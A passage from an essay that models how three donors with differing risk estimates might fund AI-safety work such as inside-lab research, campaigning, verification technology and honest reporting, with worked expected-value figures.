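When people defer to others before forming their own estimates, information is lost. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", and cites the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who becomes more confident when forecasters who don't usually agree reach the same answer. Their agreement is informative only if they reached their answers separately. People could therefore publish both their independent estimate and the one they act on after hearing from others.

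### Work that keeps its value across estimates

A mixture of routes can fail if one undoes another. In the donors' bargain, $25 million of inside-lab work raises n by 0.25 points and $5 million goes to campaigning. If the campaign persuaded safety staff to quit, Ana would still think it worthwhile until it undid about 31% of that rise, but Ben only until it undid 2%. Ben should therefore negotiate over the campaign's message as well as its budget.

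Some projects might suit all three donors. Suppose $10 million spent on verification technology bought half as much q, half as much n and half as much h as the same money would buy on the route specialising in each. Ana would value it at 0.145 points and Chloe at 0.103, more than each expects from her favourite route. Ben would value it at 0.068, well above what he expects from campaigning or enhancement but below the 0.095 he expects from work inside labs.

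That result depends on verification being useful without a halt. Companies could use it to check that a rival had kept a promise to slow down, and governments could use it to enforce limits on dangerous training. If verification had no effect on n, it would be worth only 0.100 points to Ana, 0.060 to Chloe and 0.020 to Ben, and each would rather fund their own favourite. Engineers who want support from all three should therefore design tools that work between two companies as well as two governments.

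Honest public reporting can also help all three routes. Accurate accounts of accidents and failed safety tests give legislators firmer evidence than a prediction, and let safety staff at one company learn from another's mistakes. If the results are reassuring, pessimists learn that n may be higher than they thought.

Better evidence can be valuable even when it doesn't reduce the danger directly. Suppose a donor thinks n is equally likely to be 10% or 55%, and puts q at 10% and h at 75%. The donor can buy points of q and n at the same prices as Ana. Without more information, the best use of $10 million is inside-lab work, which adds 0.090 points. If the donor could learn which n was right before giving, the expected gain would rise to 0.110, so it would be worth spending up to 18% of the budget to find out. A real report would be worth less because it couldn't settle n completely.

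Publishing safety findings can itself be the harmful act that the most optimistic person takes, for example if a report explains how to carry out a new kind of attack. A company could instead tell the public what its model did and how often, and show the method only to inspectors.
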